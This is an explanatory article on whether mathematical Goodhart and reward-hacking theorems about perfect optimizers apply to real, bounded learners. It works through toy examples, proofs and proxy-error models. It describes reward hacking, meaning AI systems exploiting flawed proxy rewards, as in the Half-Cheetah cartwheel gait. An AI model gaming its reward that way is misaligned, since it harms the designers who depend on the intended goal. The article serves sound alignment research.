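# Do Goodhart theorems about perfect optimizers apply to real, limited learners?

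## What do Goodhart theorems say, and what is disputed about them?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure of a goal tends to become less reliable once people use it to make decisions. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed the idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives the example of a university department that measures research success by counting publications. At first the count and the research improve together. Then its members start to flood journals with variations of the same paper, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

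As an adage, Goodhart's law doesn't specify when the damage comes or how bad it is. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimization makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its stand-in collapse. They describe four mechanisms: selection for noise, a move into extreme conditions where the old relationship fails, interventions that break a causal link, and other agents who game the measure. Selection for noise is the mildest. Suppose the measure equals the goal plus independent, bell-curve noise. Picking the highest measured value also selects for favorable noise, so the goal comes out lower than the measure suggests, but still higher than it would have without selection. If goal and noise have equal variance, half of the measured gain is real on average. The department's case is worse, because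 there the goal falls while the measure is still rising, which is a Goodhart drop.

A Goodhart theorem is a mathematical result about when optimizing an imperfect measure of a goal can, must or cannot harm that goal. To prove one, an author must specify exactly what the designer wants, what the optimizer pursues instead, and which behaviours the optimizer can choose from.

### The cleaning robot

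Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, introduce these concepts with a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is the quantity the designer cares about, in this case one point for each clean room, written [1,1,1]. The proxy reward is the imperfect substitute that the robot's training optimizes. A policy is a rule that says how likely each action is in each situation. In the simplest version, the robot either cleans or leaves each room, which gives eight policies.

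A policy's return is the sum of the rewards it collects over a run, usually with later rewards discounted. The score of a policy π is its expected return, J(π), which is the average return over many runs. Each of the eight policies gives the same return on every run, so its J is the total reward for the rooms it cleans.

| Rooms cleaned | True reward [1,1,1] | Proxy [1,1,0] | Proxy [1,0,0] |
|---|---|---|---|
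| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| attic, bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| attic, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| all three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy [1,1,0] omits the kitchen, but this does no harm. A policy that scores higher than another on this proxy cleans at least one more room out of the attic and bedroom. The other policy can make up at most one room by cleaning the kitchen, so it can tie in true reward but never lead. The proxy [1,0,0] also omits the bedroom, and it can reverse the true ranking of two policies. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on this proxy and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, but their true rewards are 1 and 2. A robot that switched from the second policy to the first would raise its proxy reward and halve its true reward.

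Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable when at least one such reversal exists, that is, when there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Whether a pair is hackable depends on the policy set, meaning the policies the claim covers. If the robot can act at random, the pair with proxy [1,1,0] becomes hackable. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 1.5. Cleaning only the attic gives 1 and 1, so switching to it raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all random policies, every proxy is hackable unless it is constant or ranks policies exactly as the true reward does.

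The argmax is the policy with the highest proxy return, and the argmax idealization is the assumption that a learner finds this policy. The assumption does not always determine which policy it finds. Under the proxy [1,0,0], four policies tie with the highest proxy return of 1, and their true returns range from 1 to 3. Something other than the proxy has to break the tie, so a perfect optimizer of this bad proxy might clean the whole house.

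### How real learners fall short

A bounded learner has limited capacity, data and search, and reaches its policy by heuristics such as gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters slightly in the direction that improves its score. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) splits such a learner's shortfall into three parts. The paper covers prediction problems, where the learner tries to minimize a loss L, but the same split applies to a policy that tries to maximize proxy reward.

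Take four functions: f*, the best of all functions; f_F, the best that the learner's own family of functions contains; f_n, the member of the family that does best on the n training examples; and f̃, the one that the training algorithm actually returns. Then

L(f̃) − L(f*) = [L(f_F) − L(f*)] + [L(f_n) − L(f_F)] + [L(f̃) − L(f_n)].

The first bracket is approximation error, which arises because the family may contain nothing as good as f*. The second is estimation error, which comes from having only a finite sample. The third is optimization error, which occurs when the algorithm stops before finding the best fit to that sample. A cleaning robot could have all three if its controller is too small to handle stairs, it trained in only a dozen houses, and its training run stopped early because the money ran out.

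*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses this split to argue against what it calls the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that training yields a model that satisfies its objective. The paper takes all three terms to be nonnegative, and in practice nonzero, but optimization error can be negative. The function f_n is only the best on the sample, so a learner that stops earlier can do better in the world than f_n would. This is one reason engineers use early stopping, which means halting training before it converges. The other reason is that it saves computation. Bottou and Bousquet point out that the sample is only an approximation anyway, so there is little sense in fitting it very accurately.

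The split measures how far the learner falls short of the best possible proxy reward, and if the proxy is bad, falling short may protect the designer. But not every limitation offers this protection. Maier and colleagues observe that approximation and optimization error leave the objective unchanged, while a finite sample changes it, because the learner then optimizes its score on the training examples, which is itself a proxy for the intended score. Too little data can therefore add to the proxy's error instead of weakening the optimization of the proxy.

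The imperfect solution a learner reaches depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the training signal equally well. None of these terms describes which solution that will be. Among the four policies that tie under [1,0,0], a bias towards doing as little as possible would select cleaning only the attic, and a bias towards treating rooms uniformly would select cleaning the whole house.

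### Optimization pressure and how to measure it

Optimization pressure is how far a process pushes up the proxy reward. Researchers gauge it by the number of training steps, the number of samples searched, or the distance between the final policy and the base policy, where optimization starts (for instance, a pretrained language model).

For that distance the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a policy π and a base policy π₀ it is

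KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π favours outputs that π₀ would rarely produce. A policy that always gives an answer to which the base policy assigned a probability of one in a hundred has moved by log 100, about 4.6 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms).

The simplest way to apply optimization pressure is best-of-n, which draws n candidates from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing any parameters. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compute its KL divergence from the base policy as log n − (n − 1)/n. This gives about 5.9 nats for a thousand candidates and 10 for sixty thousand, so sixty times as many candidates add only about four nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the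 best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is in general only an upper bound. For example, if the base policy always gives the same answer, best-of-n gives that answer too, and the divergence is zero for every n.

KL divergence is a useful measure of optimization pressure within one method, but it is misleading for comparing different methods. Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by making rewarded actions more likely, produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in proxy reward. Gao and colleagues explain why a given amount of divergence doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of pressure. A policy can change in ways that don't affect reward, which increases divergence without adding pressure, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while barely increasing divergence.

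### The limit view and the bounded-learner view

On the limit view, theorems about perfect optimizers describe the behavior that systems approach as they get stronger. The essay *Goodhart's Curse*, named after a term coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argues for this view from the statistics of selection. Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. Suppose five actions are each worth 10, with estimates that are off by about 2, and five others are each worth −20, with estimates that are off by about 100. Even though no estimate is biased, one of the bad actions will have the highest estimate about nine times in ten. With more options, the average error in the winner's estimate grows.

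The argument does not require an optimizer that inspects every option. Gradient ascent on a flawed estimate also exploits the estimate's errors, so on the limit view a bounded learner is one that has not optimized very far yet. More parameters, data and computation let it search a larger space and find smaller loopholes. Since nobody can know in advance where the true reward will start to fall, Maier and colleagues argue for a principled limit on optimization. However, according to the essay, nobody had yet written out convincingly the exact conditions under which the curse applies. If the goal and the measure have a joint normal distribution with positive correlation, picking the option with the highest measure is still the best strategy for the goal.

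Defenders of the bounded-learner view reply that real training differs in kind from perfect optimization. Training by trial and error strengthens the actions that a policy takes, so it doesn't reinforce an exploit (a policy or output with high proxy reward and low true reward) unless the learner first finds it or something that leads to it. Inductive bias then determines which of the many high-scoring policies the learner reaches, and the designers stop the run when they like the result. More computation may only refine the same sort of policy, without bringing the learner closer to the policy that maximizes proxy reward.

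The 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* makes a related argument about what the trained system itself pursues. It denies that highly capable trained policies will by default be "reward optimizers", which it defines as agents that earn much reward and would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which reinforce actions directly and do not plan with a model of the world.

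### Three questions inside the dispute

"Do the theorems apply to real learners?" can be read as three separate questions. Much of the disagreement persists because people who seem to contradict each other are often answering different ones.

The proofs show whether a given theorem assumes a perfect optimizer. Skalse and colleagues explicitly do not assume one. By "optimising" they mean any search that tends to move towards higher proxy reward, whether or not it reaches even a local optimum. The theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which Neth examines, does concern the optimum. If a sequence of states converges to one with the highest possible proxy value, every feature that the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest level. The objection that no learner finds the argmax therefore applies to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem but not to the more general result from Skalse and colleagues.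 That result, however, shows only that proxy and true reward can move in opposite directions, not that any learner will encounter this. Skalse and colleagues themselves say that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked.

Whether behaviour *near* the optimum resembles behaviour *at* it is also a mathematical question, and the answer depends on the shape of the two rewards. In Neth's toy example, the true value is happiness plus beauty, x + y, and the proxy is happiness alone. Resources are limited so that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither quantity can fall below zero. Suppose an optimizer starts at x = 3, y = 3, where the true value is 6, and raises x. Beauty can stay at 3 until spare resources run out at x ≈ 3.58, where the true value is about 6.58. Raising x further reduces beauty, and at x = 4 the true value is back at 6, though the proxy has already reached 94 per cent of its maximum.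 Raising the proxy to its maximum lowers the true value to about 4.25. An optimizer that stops at x = 4 therefore ends with the same true value it started with, and one that starts at x = 2, y = 2 ends up slightly better off even if it maximizes the proxy. With other pairs of rewards, the true value could fall much earlier. Neth objects that the convergence theorem doesn't settle any of this, because without further assumptions about the path it gives no rate.

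Only observation can show whether stronger learners move towards the optimum. "Stronger" may mean a larger network, more data, longer training or a wider search, and these do not all have the same effect. With the amount of data fixed, a larger family of functions lowers approximation error and raises estimation error. Bottou and Bousquet find that when computing time is limited, stochastic gradient descent, which updates on one random example at a time, gives the best results on new data, although it is among the worst of the methods they compare at optimizing the training score. A better learner is thus not always a better optimizer. Designers may also use added resources to change the proxy itself, which moves the optimum too.

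Whether learners approach the argmax does not settle how much harm to expect. Someone may accept that they do and still expect little harm, if the true reward drops only in the last few per cent of the way, which no training run reaches. A person who is sure that no learner will get near the argmax may still expect harm, because the true reward starts to fall halfway there.

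## Which of the theorems need a perfect optimizer?

The most general of the theorems doesn't involve an optimizer. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward, and their proof doesn't consider how a learner might get from one policy to the other. They chose this definition because training is hard to predict. Reinforcement learning often settles on a policy far from the best one, and a better search method can then find behaviour that nobody has seen before. Their example is Half-Cheetah, a standard test in which a simulated body learns to run. Researchers who improved the search found a cartwheeling gait that scored so far above earlier policies that it broke the simulator. This example contradicts both the assumption that learners always reach the optimum and the assumption that they stay at the policies they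 first settle on.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The setting is a finite Markov decision process, which consists of a list of states, a list of actions, and fixed probabilities for which state follows each action. The proof depends on visit counts. The visit count of a state s and an action a is the expected number of times that policy π takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted by a factor γ per step:

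F^π(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

Each visit earns the reward R(s, a), so the expected return is a weighted sum of visit counts:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F^π(s, a).

The return is therefore linear in the visit counts, however complicated the environment is. Each policy is a point in the space of visit counts, and policies with the same return under a given reward lie on a flat surface in that space.

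A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy the same return, and two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. Theorem 1 covers any policy set that contains an open set, which roughly means that it contains some policy and every policy with close enough action probabilities. On such a set, two non-trivial reward functions can be unhackable only if they are equivalent.

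A single choice among three options shows why. Suppose the options have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and proxy rewards of 1, 1 and 0. If the agent always picks the same option, the proxy is safe, because it ties the first two options but never ranks a worse option above a better one. Now suppose the agent randomizes, starting with a probability of one third for each option. If it lowers the first probability by 0.02, raises the second by 0.03 and lowers the third by 0.01, the proxy return goes up by 0.01 and the true return goes down by 0.01.

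The general proof works the same way. Suppose two rewards never disagree on an open set. Each point in the set lies on two flat surfaces, one where the first return is constant and one where the second is. If these surfaces differed, they would cut the neighbourhood of the point into wedges, and in one wedge the first return would be higher and the second lower. The rewards would then disagree, so the surfaces must coincide, and the two rewards tie the same policies within the neighbourhood. Because returns are linear in visit counts, the same is true of policies that are far apart. If two distant policies tie under the first reward, we can shrink the difference between their visit counts until it fits inside the neighbourhood. The resulting pair still ties under the first reward, so it also ties under the second, and scaling the difference back up preserves the tie. Two rewards that have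 the same ties and never disagree must rank all policies identically.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem by comparing gradients. The gradient of a return is the direction in which changing the policy raises that return fastest. If the gradients of the two returns point in different directions at some policy, some small step raises one return and lowers the other. If they point in the same direction everywhere, the two returns rank policies identically. Unlike the first proof, this one does not require both returns to be linear in the same visit counts, so it also covers world models, which are learned models of how an environment responds to actions. Under a world model, a policy's visit counts can differ from the real ones. Even if an agent has exactly the right reward, a slightly wrong world model can therefore make a policy change raise the predicted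 return while lowering the real one.

Theorem 1 guarantees that harmful steps exist, but whether training takes one depends on the learner. In the three-option example, starting from equal probabilities, the steepest way to raise the proxy return is to shift probability from the third option equally to the first two. Adding 0.01 to each of those raises the proxy return by 0.02 and the true return by 0.03. A harmful step is also available at this starting policy, but gradient ascent doesn't take it.

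Corollary 2 shows that reversals can occur even among policies that a competent but imperfect learner could end up with. It extends the theorem to the set of policies whose return is within any fixed margin of the maximum, and to the set of nearly deterministic policies, which in every state give one action at least some fixed probability below 1. The cleaning robot with true reward [1,1,1] and proxy [1,1,0] provides an example. One policy always cleans the attic and the kitchen and cleans the bedroom 95 per cent of the time, for a proxy return of 1.95 and a true return of 2.95. Another always cleans the attic and the bedroom and never the kitchen, for a proxy return of 2 and a true return of 2. Both are nearly deterministic and nearly optimal for the proxy, but switching from the first to the second gains 0.05 in proxy return and loses 0.95 in true return.

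A weakness of the definition is that it counts reversals of any size. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls this restrictive and works out how large reversals can get for world models. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's transition probabilities are off by at most 0.001 in total variation distance (the largest error in the probability of any set of next states). If one policy has the higher return in the model and another has the higher return in the real environment, the two gaps in return cannot both exceed a certain limit. With a planning horizon of about 10 steps, that limit is about 0.09, where the highest possible return is 10. With a horizon of 100 steps, it is about 9 out of 100, roughly ten times larger as a share of the highest possible return. Similarly, if a proxy reward is never off by more than η in any step, no reversal can exceed η/(1 − γ) under both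 rewards, where γ is the discount factor. Designers seldom have such a bound on the proxy's error, because its worst errors tend to be in situations they did not check.

The definition is also symmetric, which Skalse and colleagues regard as its main problem. A complex behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward makes a pair hackable, even though a learner is very unlikely to find it. A robot learning to wash dishes will not solve climate change, so it is harmless that its proxy undervalues doing so. Simple behaviours of this kind are more worrying, because a learner may find them early, leading the designers to trust the proxy, and further optimization then leads away from them. The paper suggests weighting each reversal by the probability that a learner would encounter the policies involved. That would make the theory more realistic but bring back assumptions about the optimizer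 that Theorem 1 does not need.

### Finite policy sets and neural networks

On finite policy sets, however, every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is not equivalent to it but never reverses any of its strict preferences (Theorem 2). Skalse and colleagues prove this by gradually turning the true reward into its negative. Every strict preference must reverse along the way, and it must pass through a tie before it does. At the first tie, no preference has reversed yet, so the reward at that point is a safe proxy.

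The theorem as first published required only two policies with different visit counts, which is not enough. If a set contains just policies A and B, and the true reward ranks A higher, then every proxy either ranks A higher (equivalent), ranks B higher (hackable) or ties them (trivial). *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the missing condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. It calls the omission minor because the condition excludes only degenerate cases and the rest of the proof stands.

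Theorem 2 may seem encouraging for neural networks, because a network can realise only the policies that some setting of its parameters produces. A language model's states are the texts it may have to continue. These vastly outnumber its parameters, so its policies form a lower-dimensional subset of the space of all policies. This subset contains no open set, so Theorem 1 does not apply to it directly. Computers also store each parameter with limited precision, so strictly speaking the number of policies is finite.

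But the theorem shows only that *some* safe proxy exists, which is no reason to think the proxy in use is safe. Which proxies are safe depends on the true reward. If the cleaning robot's three rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives each room one point is safe. If the last room, the kitchen, is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, even though the kitchen is worth more. A designer who is unsure whether a clean kitchen is worth 2 or 3 can't tell whether this proxy is safe. The proxy constructed in the proof doesn't help, since building it requires knowing the true reward.

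A safe proxy may also have very little room to differ from the true reward. Skalse and colleagues define a simplification as a proxy that turns some strict preferences into ties but reverses none and keeps every existing tie. Their Theorem 3 gives a test for whether a non-trivial simplification exists. The test groups the policies that tie under the true reward and takes the directions in which visit counts differ within each group. A simplification has to preserve all these ties at once, and it exists only if the directions from all the groups together span at least two dimensions fewer than the visit counts of the whole set of policies. An environment with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies, which have 24 conceivable strict rankings. Reward functions can produce 12 of these, and in each one only one pair of policies can be tied without tying all four.

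For infinite policy sets that contain no open set, the answer depends on the set. Suppose the true reward ranks policy A above B and B above C, and a proxy ties B with C but still puts A on top. This proxy is safe if the set consists of A and all mixtures of B and C. The proxy becomes unsafe if the set also includes mixtures of A and C, because a policy that is mostly C with a little A beats B on the proxy but loses to B on the true reward if the share of A is small enough.

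A thin slice does not protect a network from reversals either, so failing the open-set condition is unlikely to prevent hackability. The gradient argument also works with the network's parameters in place of the action probabilities. If the gradients of proxy return and true return point in different directions at some setting of the parameters, then some small change to the parameters raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, apart from rounding. In a network with many parameters, the two gradients would line up at every setting only by a remarkable coincidence.

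Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must prevent reward hacking by restricting the set of policies or controlling optimization. They recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment. They also observed in 2022 that some care had usually been enough to avoid reward hacking in practice.

### Proxies that leave things out

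A theorem can show that a learner ends up somewhere bad only if it specifies something about where optimization leads. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) does this with a model of limited resources. The state of the world is a list of L attributes. The designer's true utility U increases with every attribute, while the proxy increases with only some of them and ignores the rest. A function C of the state must stay at or below zero, and because C also increases with every attribute, the designer cannot have unlimited amounts of everything. Each attribute also has a minimum level.

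A robot then changes the state continuously. In the model, only the resource limit and an assumption called complete optimization constrain the robot's path. Under this assumption, proxy utility comes arbitrarily close to its upper limit, or grows without bound if it has none.

Their example is a content recommender. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Their squares may add up to at most 100, and the proxy covers only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit of each measured attribute and 7 of each omitted one, so that true utility is 16. If it raises the measured pair evenly at the expense of the other two, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, and then falls. When the measured attributes reach 7 and the omitted ones 1, utility is back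 at 16 and the proxy is at 99 per cent of its maximum. If no attribute can drop below zero, complete optimization ends with a utility of about 14.1, which is lower than at the start but not disastrous.

Unbounded loss requires two further conditions, which Theorem 2 of the paper states. First, for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u must form a compact set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. If both conditions hold, true utility ends up at or below u, however low u is.

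The theorem depends on compactness. If utility is x + y and the resource limit is x + y ≤ 10, every unit taken from y can become a unit of x, so a robot that wastes nothing can increase x forever without lowering the designer's utility. The set of acceptable states is then unbounded, and so not compact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that compactness holds under three conditions: utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, every extra unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resource, and the utility each attribute yields per unit of resource falls towards zero. Such diminishing returns are common in economics, but they are an assumption about what the designer wants.

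The proof needs less optimization than the theorem assumes. Compactness guarantees a highest proxy value, P, among the feasible states with utility of at least u. By sacrificing some of an omitted attribute, the robot can free resources and push the proxy above P. True utility is then below u for as long as the proxy stays above P, because every feasible state with a proxy value that high has utility below u. The proof uses complete optimization only to ensure that the robot passes P, so a bounded learner that passes P and stops there also ends up with true utility below u.

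How close P is to the optimum depends on the functions. In Neth's example, true value is x + y, the proxy is x, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If the floor at zero is removed, so that y can fall without limit, the proxy's upper limit is about 4.322. For a robot that starts at x = 3, y = 3, the true value must be lower than at the start once x passes 4, which is 93 per cent of the limit. The true value is certain to be negative only once x passes about 4.318, or 99.9 per cent of the limit. The unbounded losses all lie between that point and the limit.

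Stopping early isn't automatically safe in this model either. A robot might slightly increase a measured attribute while greatly reducing an omitted one, which lowers true utility from the start. Against the worst such robot, the designer's best option is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also consider efficient robots, which give up omitted attributes only to free resources for measured ones. If the proxy covers the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resource, then near the starting state every proxy gain by an efficient robot is also a true gain. A designer can repeat these gains by updating the proxy, as long as the robot moves slowly enough between updates. If the robot can leave every omitted attribute unchanged, a suitable proxy gives true gains at any distance. These results support the view that limits on optimization can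 protect the designer, but the local guarantee only helps a designer who knows which attributes currently matter most and can measure them.

### An agent that knows its environment

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, adopt the argmax idealization outright. Their agent carries out the policy

π̂ = argmax over π of Σ ρ*(o | π) · r̂(o),

where r̂(o) is the proxy reward of outcome o and ρ*(o | π) is the true probability that policy π leads to that outcome. The agent also has complete knowledge of the environment. Its reward is "consequentialist", which means that it depends only on outcomes and not on the actions that led to them.

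The paper measures catastrophe against two baselines. The first, V₀, is the best expected true reward that a policy can get when it is chosen without information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot run by an untrained network falls over, which is useless but harmless. The second, V̄, is the expected true reward that a fully informed agent gets by maximizing a reward function that carries no information about those wishes. For example, a superintelligent robot that maximized a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. Marklund and colleagues have in mind settings where V̄ is close to zero and V₀ is well above it. They set a safety threshold V† between the two and call any performance below it catastrophic.

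Theorem 1 gives the least information that a proxy must carry about the true reward r* if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1 / p_att) · KL( Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2) ).

I is the mutual information, in bits. Bern(p) is a coin that lands heads with probability p, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of true reward in the second baseline. A capable agent that aims at a given outcome has some probability of bringing it about, averaged over possible environments. The attainability p_att is the highest such average for any outcome.

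Both factors can be explained by treating the proxy as a ranked list of outcomes. The designer writes the list before anyone knows which outcomes will be attainable, and the agent later takes the highest entry it can attain. If one outcome in a million is attainable, the agent will typically go about a million entries down, so the entries down to that depth have to be safe. This gives the attainability factor, 1/p_att. The KL factor is roughly the information needed per entry, which grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

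If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, the KL factor is about 4 bits. The proxy must then carry at least four million bits if the attainability is one in a million, and at least four billion if it is one in a billion. A person's choice between two given outcomes carries at most one bit, so a designer who relied on such choices would need at least as many comparisons as bits. Collecting four million comparisons would be expensive but feasible, while collecting four billion would probably be infeasible.

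Marklund and colleagues arrive at far larger amounts of information for a coding agent that maintains a company's software. They suppose that describing one outcome in full could take terabytes and that a safe proxy may need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. However, the bound counts the bits about the designer's wishes needed to pick out a safe outcome, not the bits needed to describe it. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, that is about 10 bits. The KL factor would reach terabytes only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare. The argument that a safe proxy needs a prohibitive amount of information therefore rests mostly on attainability.

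This result needs a perfect optimizer. In the simplified case the paper uses to explain its proof, most policies can be safe even though most outcomes are not. Suppose 99 per cent of policies are safe but only one outcome in a thousand is. An agent that compares ten policies, picked without knowledge of the environment, has at least a 90 per cent chance of a safe outcome, because that is the chance that all ten policies are safe. A perfect optimizer with an uninformative proxy reaches a safe outcome one time in a thousand. The paper also proves that a suitably restrained agent can do better than V₀, a result it calls "Goldilocks' Law".

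The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed. Learning that one blackout is bad would then be no evidence that a slightly longer one is bad too. This is a very strong assumption, since a learned reward model is meant to generalize from outcomes people have judged to those they haven't.

Theorem 2 of the paper partly relaxes the assumption. It groups outcomes into known cells, where outcomes within a cell have the same reward and rewards are independent across cells. The bound keeps its form but uses the attainability of a cell instead of a single outcome. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help the designer much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If the outcomes in a cell are always attainable or unattainable together, and the environment is deterministic, the factor does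 not shrink.

The bound is far smaller under a different assumption about attainability. Suppose a cell contains ten billion outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. The agent can then almost certainly reach some outcome in the cell, so the attainability factor drops to about 1 and the requirement falls from billions of bits to about four. Real environments presumably lie between these extremes. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalization to future work, so we don't yet know whether the required information is prohibitive for a proxy that generalizes as well as current reward models do.

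Marklund and colleagues claim in their abstract that the results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces. This claim is about objectives, and in their conclusion they are more cautious about trained systems. Developers often stop reinforcement learning early and then freeze the parameters, and the deployed system does not explicitly optimize such an objective. Some people worry that it may behave as if it did. Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when frozen systems are safe to future work.

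| Theorem | Conclusion | What it requires of the optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues, Theorem 1 | On a set that contains an open set of policies, any non-trivial proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward reverses some pair | Nothing |
| Skalse and colleagues, Theorem 2 (corrected) | On a finite set of policies, some non-trivial, non-equivalent proxy reverses no pair | Nothing |
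| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Theorem 2 | Optimizing a proxy that omits attributes eventually drives true utility below any given level | Proxy utility approaches its upper limit; the proof needs it only to pass a threshold |
| Marklund and colleagues, Theorems 1 and 2 | A safe proxy must carry a minimum amount of information | The agent finds the best policy of all and knows the true environment |

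## Is the optimum a guide to behaviour short of it?

Marklund and colleagues prove their bound for an agent that finds the best policy. Whether we can infer anything from it about weaker learners depends on how a perfect optimizer relates to imperfect ones. Physicists face a similar question when they use a theory of infinitely many molecules to describe a gas that has very many, and a philosopher of physics has worked out when this goes wrong.

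### When a limit describes what approaches it

In *Approximation and Idealization*, Norton (2012) defines an approximation as an inexact description of the system under study, and an idealization as a different system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the one under study. For example, the formula v = gt ignores air resistance, but it gives the speed of a falling stone almost exactly early in its fall. Used this way, the formula is an approximation. Someone who imagines a second stone falling in a vacuum, where the formula is exactly true, has introduced an idealization.

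The difference matters when people obtain the idealized system by taking a limit. Norton shows this with the ratio of surface area to volume in three growing shapes:

- **A capsule.** Stretch a sphere of radius 1 into a cylinder with round caps and keep lengthening it. The ratio tends to 2. The infinitely long cylinder also has a ratio of 2, so it is a good idealization of a long capsule.
- **A sphere.** Expand a sphere evenly in all directions. The ratio tends to 0, but no infinite sphere exists to have that ratio, because every point in space is a finite distance from any centre.
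- **An ellipsoid.** Stretch a sphere of radius 1 into an ever longer ellipsoid. The ratio tends to 3π/4, or about 2.36. The shape itself tends to the infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2, so the cylinder gives the wrong answer for long ellipsoids.

For Goodhart theorems, the growing shapes correspond to learners under increasing optimization pressure, the ratio to their expected true reward, and the idealized system to the argmax. A theorem about the argmax describes strong learners only if their expected true reward approaches that of the argmax as optimization pressure increases.

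Best-of-n can behave like any of the three shapes. It behaves like the capsule if the base policy gives nonzero probability to each of finitely many possible outputs, and exactly one of them, the argmax, has the highest proxy reward. As n grows, the probability that the argmax is among the candidates approaches 1, so the expected true reward approaches that of the argmax. But n may have to be very large. If the base policy produces the argmax once in a trillion draws, the limit is no guide to best-of-1,000. Best-of-n behaves like the sphere if proxy rewards have no upper bound, because then there is no argmax, just as there is no infinite sphere. It behaves like the ellipsoid if an argmax exists but the search can never produce it.

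Norton argues that when an infinite system behaves differently from the finite ones, the finite systems take priority. In one of his examples, an infinite chain of masses and springs can start moving by itself, which no finite chain can do. Physicists respond by adding conditions that make the infinite system behave like the finite ones. By the same rule, if results about the argmax don't match the behaviour of ever stronger learners, designers should rely on the learners' behaviour.

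### Proxy reward as true reward plus error

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use a model simple enough to follow all the way to the limit. Each candidate has a true reward G and a proxy reward M, with

M = G + ξ,

where ξ is the error. The candidates could be research papers, strategic plans or settings of a network's weights. An optimizer keeps only the fraction α of candidates with the highest proxy reward, so a smaller α means more optimization pressure. Best-of-n is roughly comparable to α = 1/n.

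El-Mhamdi and Hoang then ask whether M and G are still correlated among the remaining candidates. Under their weak Goodhart law, the correlation goes to zero and further optimization becomes useless. Under their strong law, it becomes negative and further optimization does harm.

Suppose first that G and ξ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variances σ_G² and σ_ξ². The expected true reward of a candidate with proxy reward M is then

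E[G | M] = k · M, where k = σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_ξ²).

Best-of-n looks only at proxy rewards, so this formula also holds for the candidate it picks. The highest of n proxy rewards is on average √(σ_G² + σ_ξ²) · eₙ, where eₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The expected true reward of the chosen candidate is therefore

σ_G² / √(σ_G² + σ_ξ²) · eₙ.

The factor eₙ is 1.54 for ten draws, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand, and it grows without limit, roughly as √(2 ln n), so more search always raises the expected true reward. If both variances are 1, the expected true reward is 1.09 at n = 10, 1.77 at n = 100 and 2.29 at n = 1,000. If the error has a hundred times the variance of the true reward, the expected true reward is only 0.32 at n = 1,000, but it still rises with n, so even unlimited optimization of a poor proxy need not do harm.

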